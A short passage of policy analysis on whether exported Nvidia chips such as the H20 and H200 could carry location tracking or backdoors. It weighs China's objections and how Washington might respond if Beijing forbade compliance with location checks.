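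China raised a similar concern in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20 and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The objection is weak for smuggled chips, because the buyer was never supposed to have them. It is more serious for a Chinese company that buys H200s under an American licence and then has to run equipment that reports to a foreign company or government. One reply is that the buyer has already had to accept conditions on who uses the chips, and confirming their location reveals little more. But Beijing could forbid its companies to comply with location checks, and Washington would then have to decide whether to stop licensed sales or let them continue without verification.
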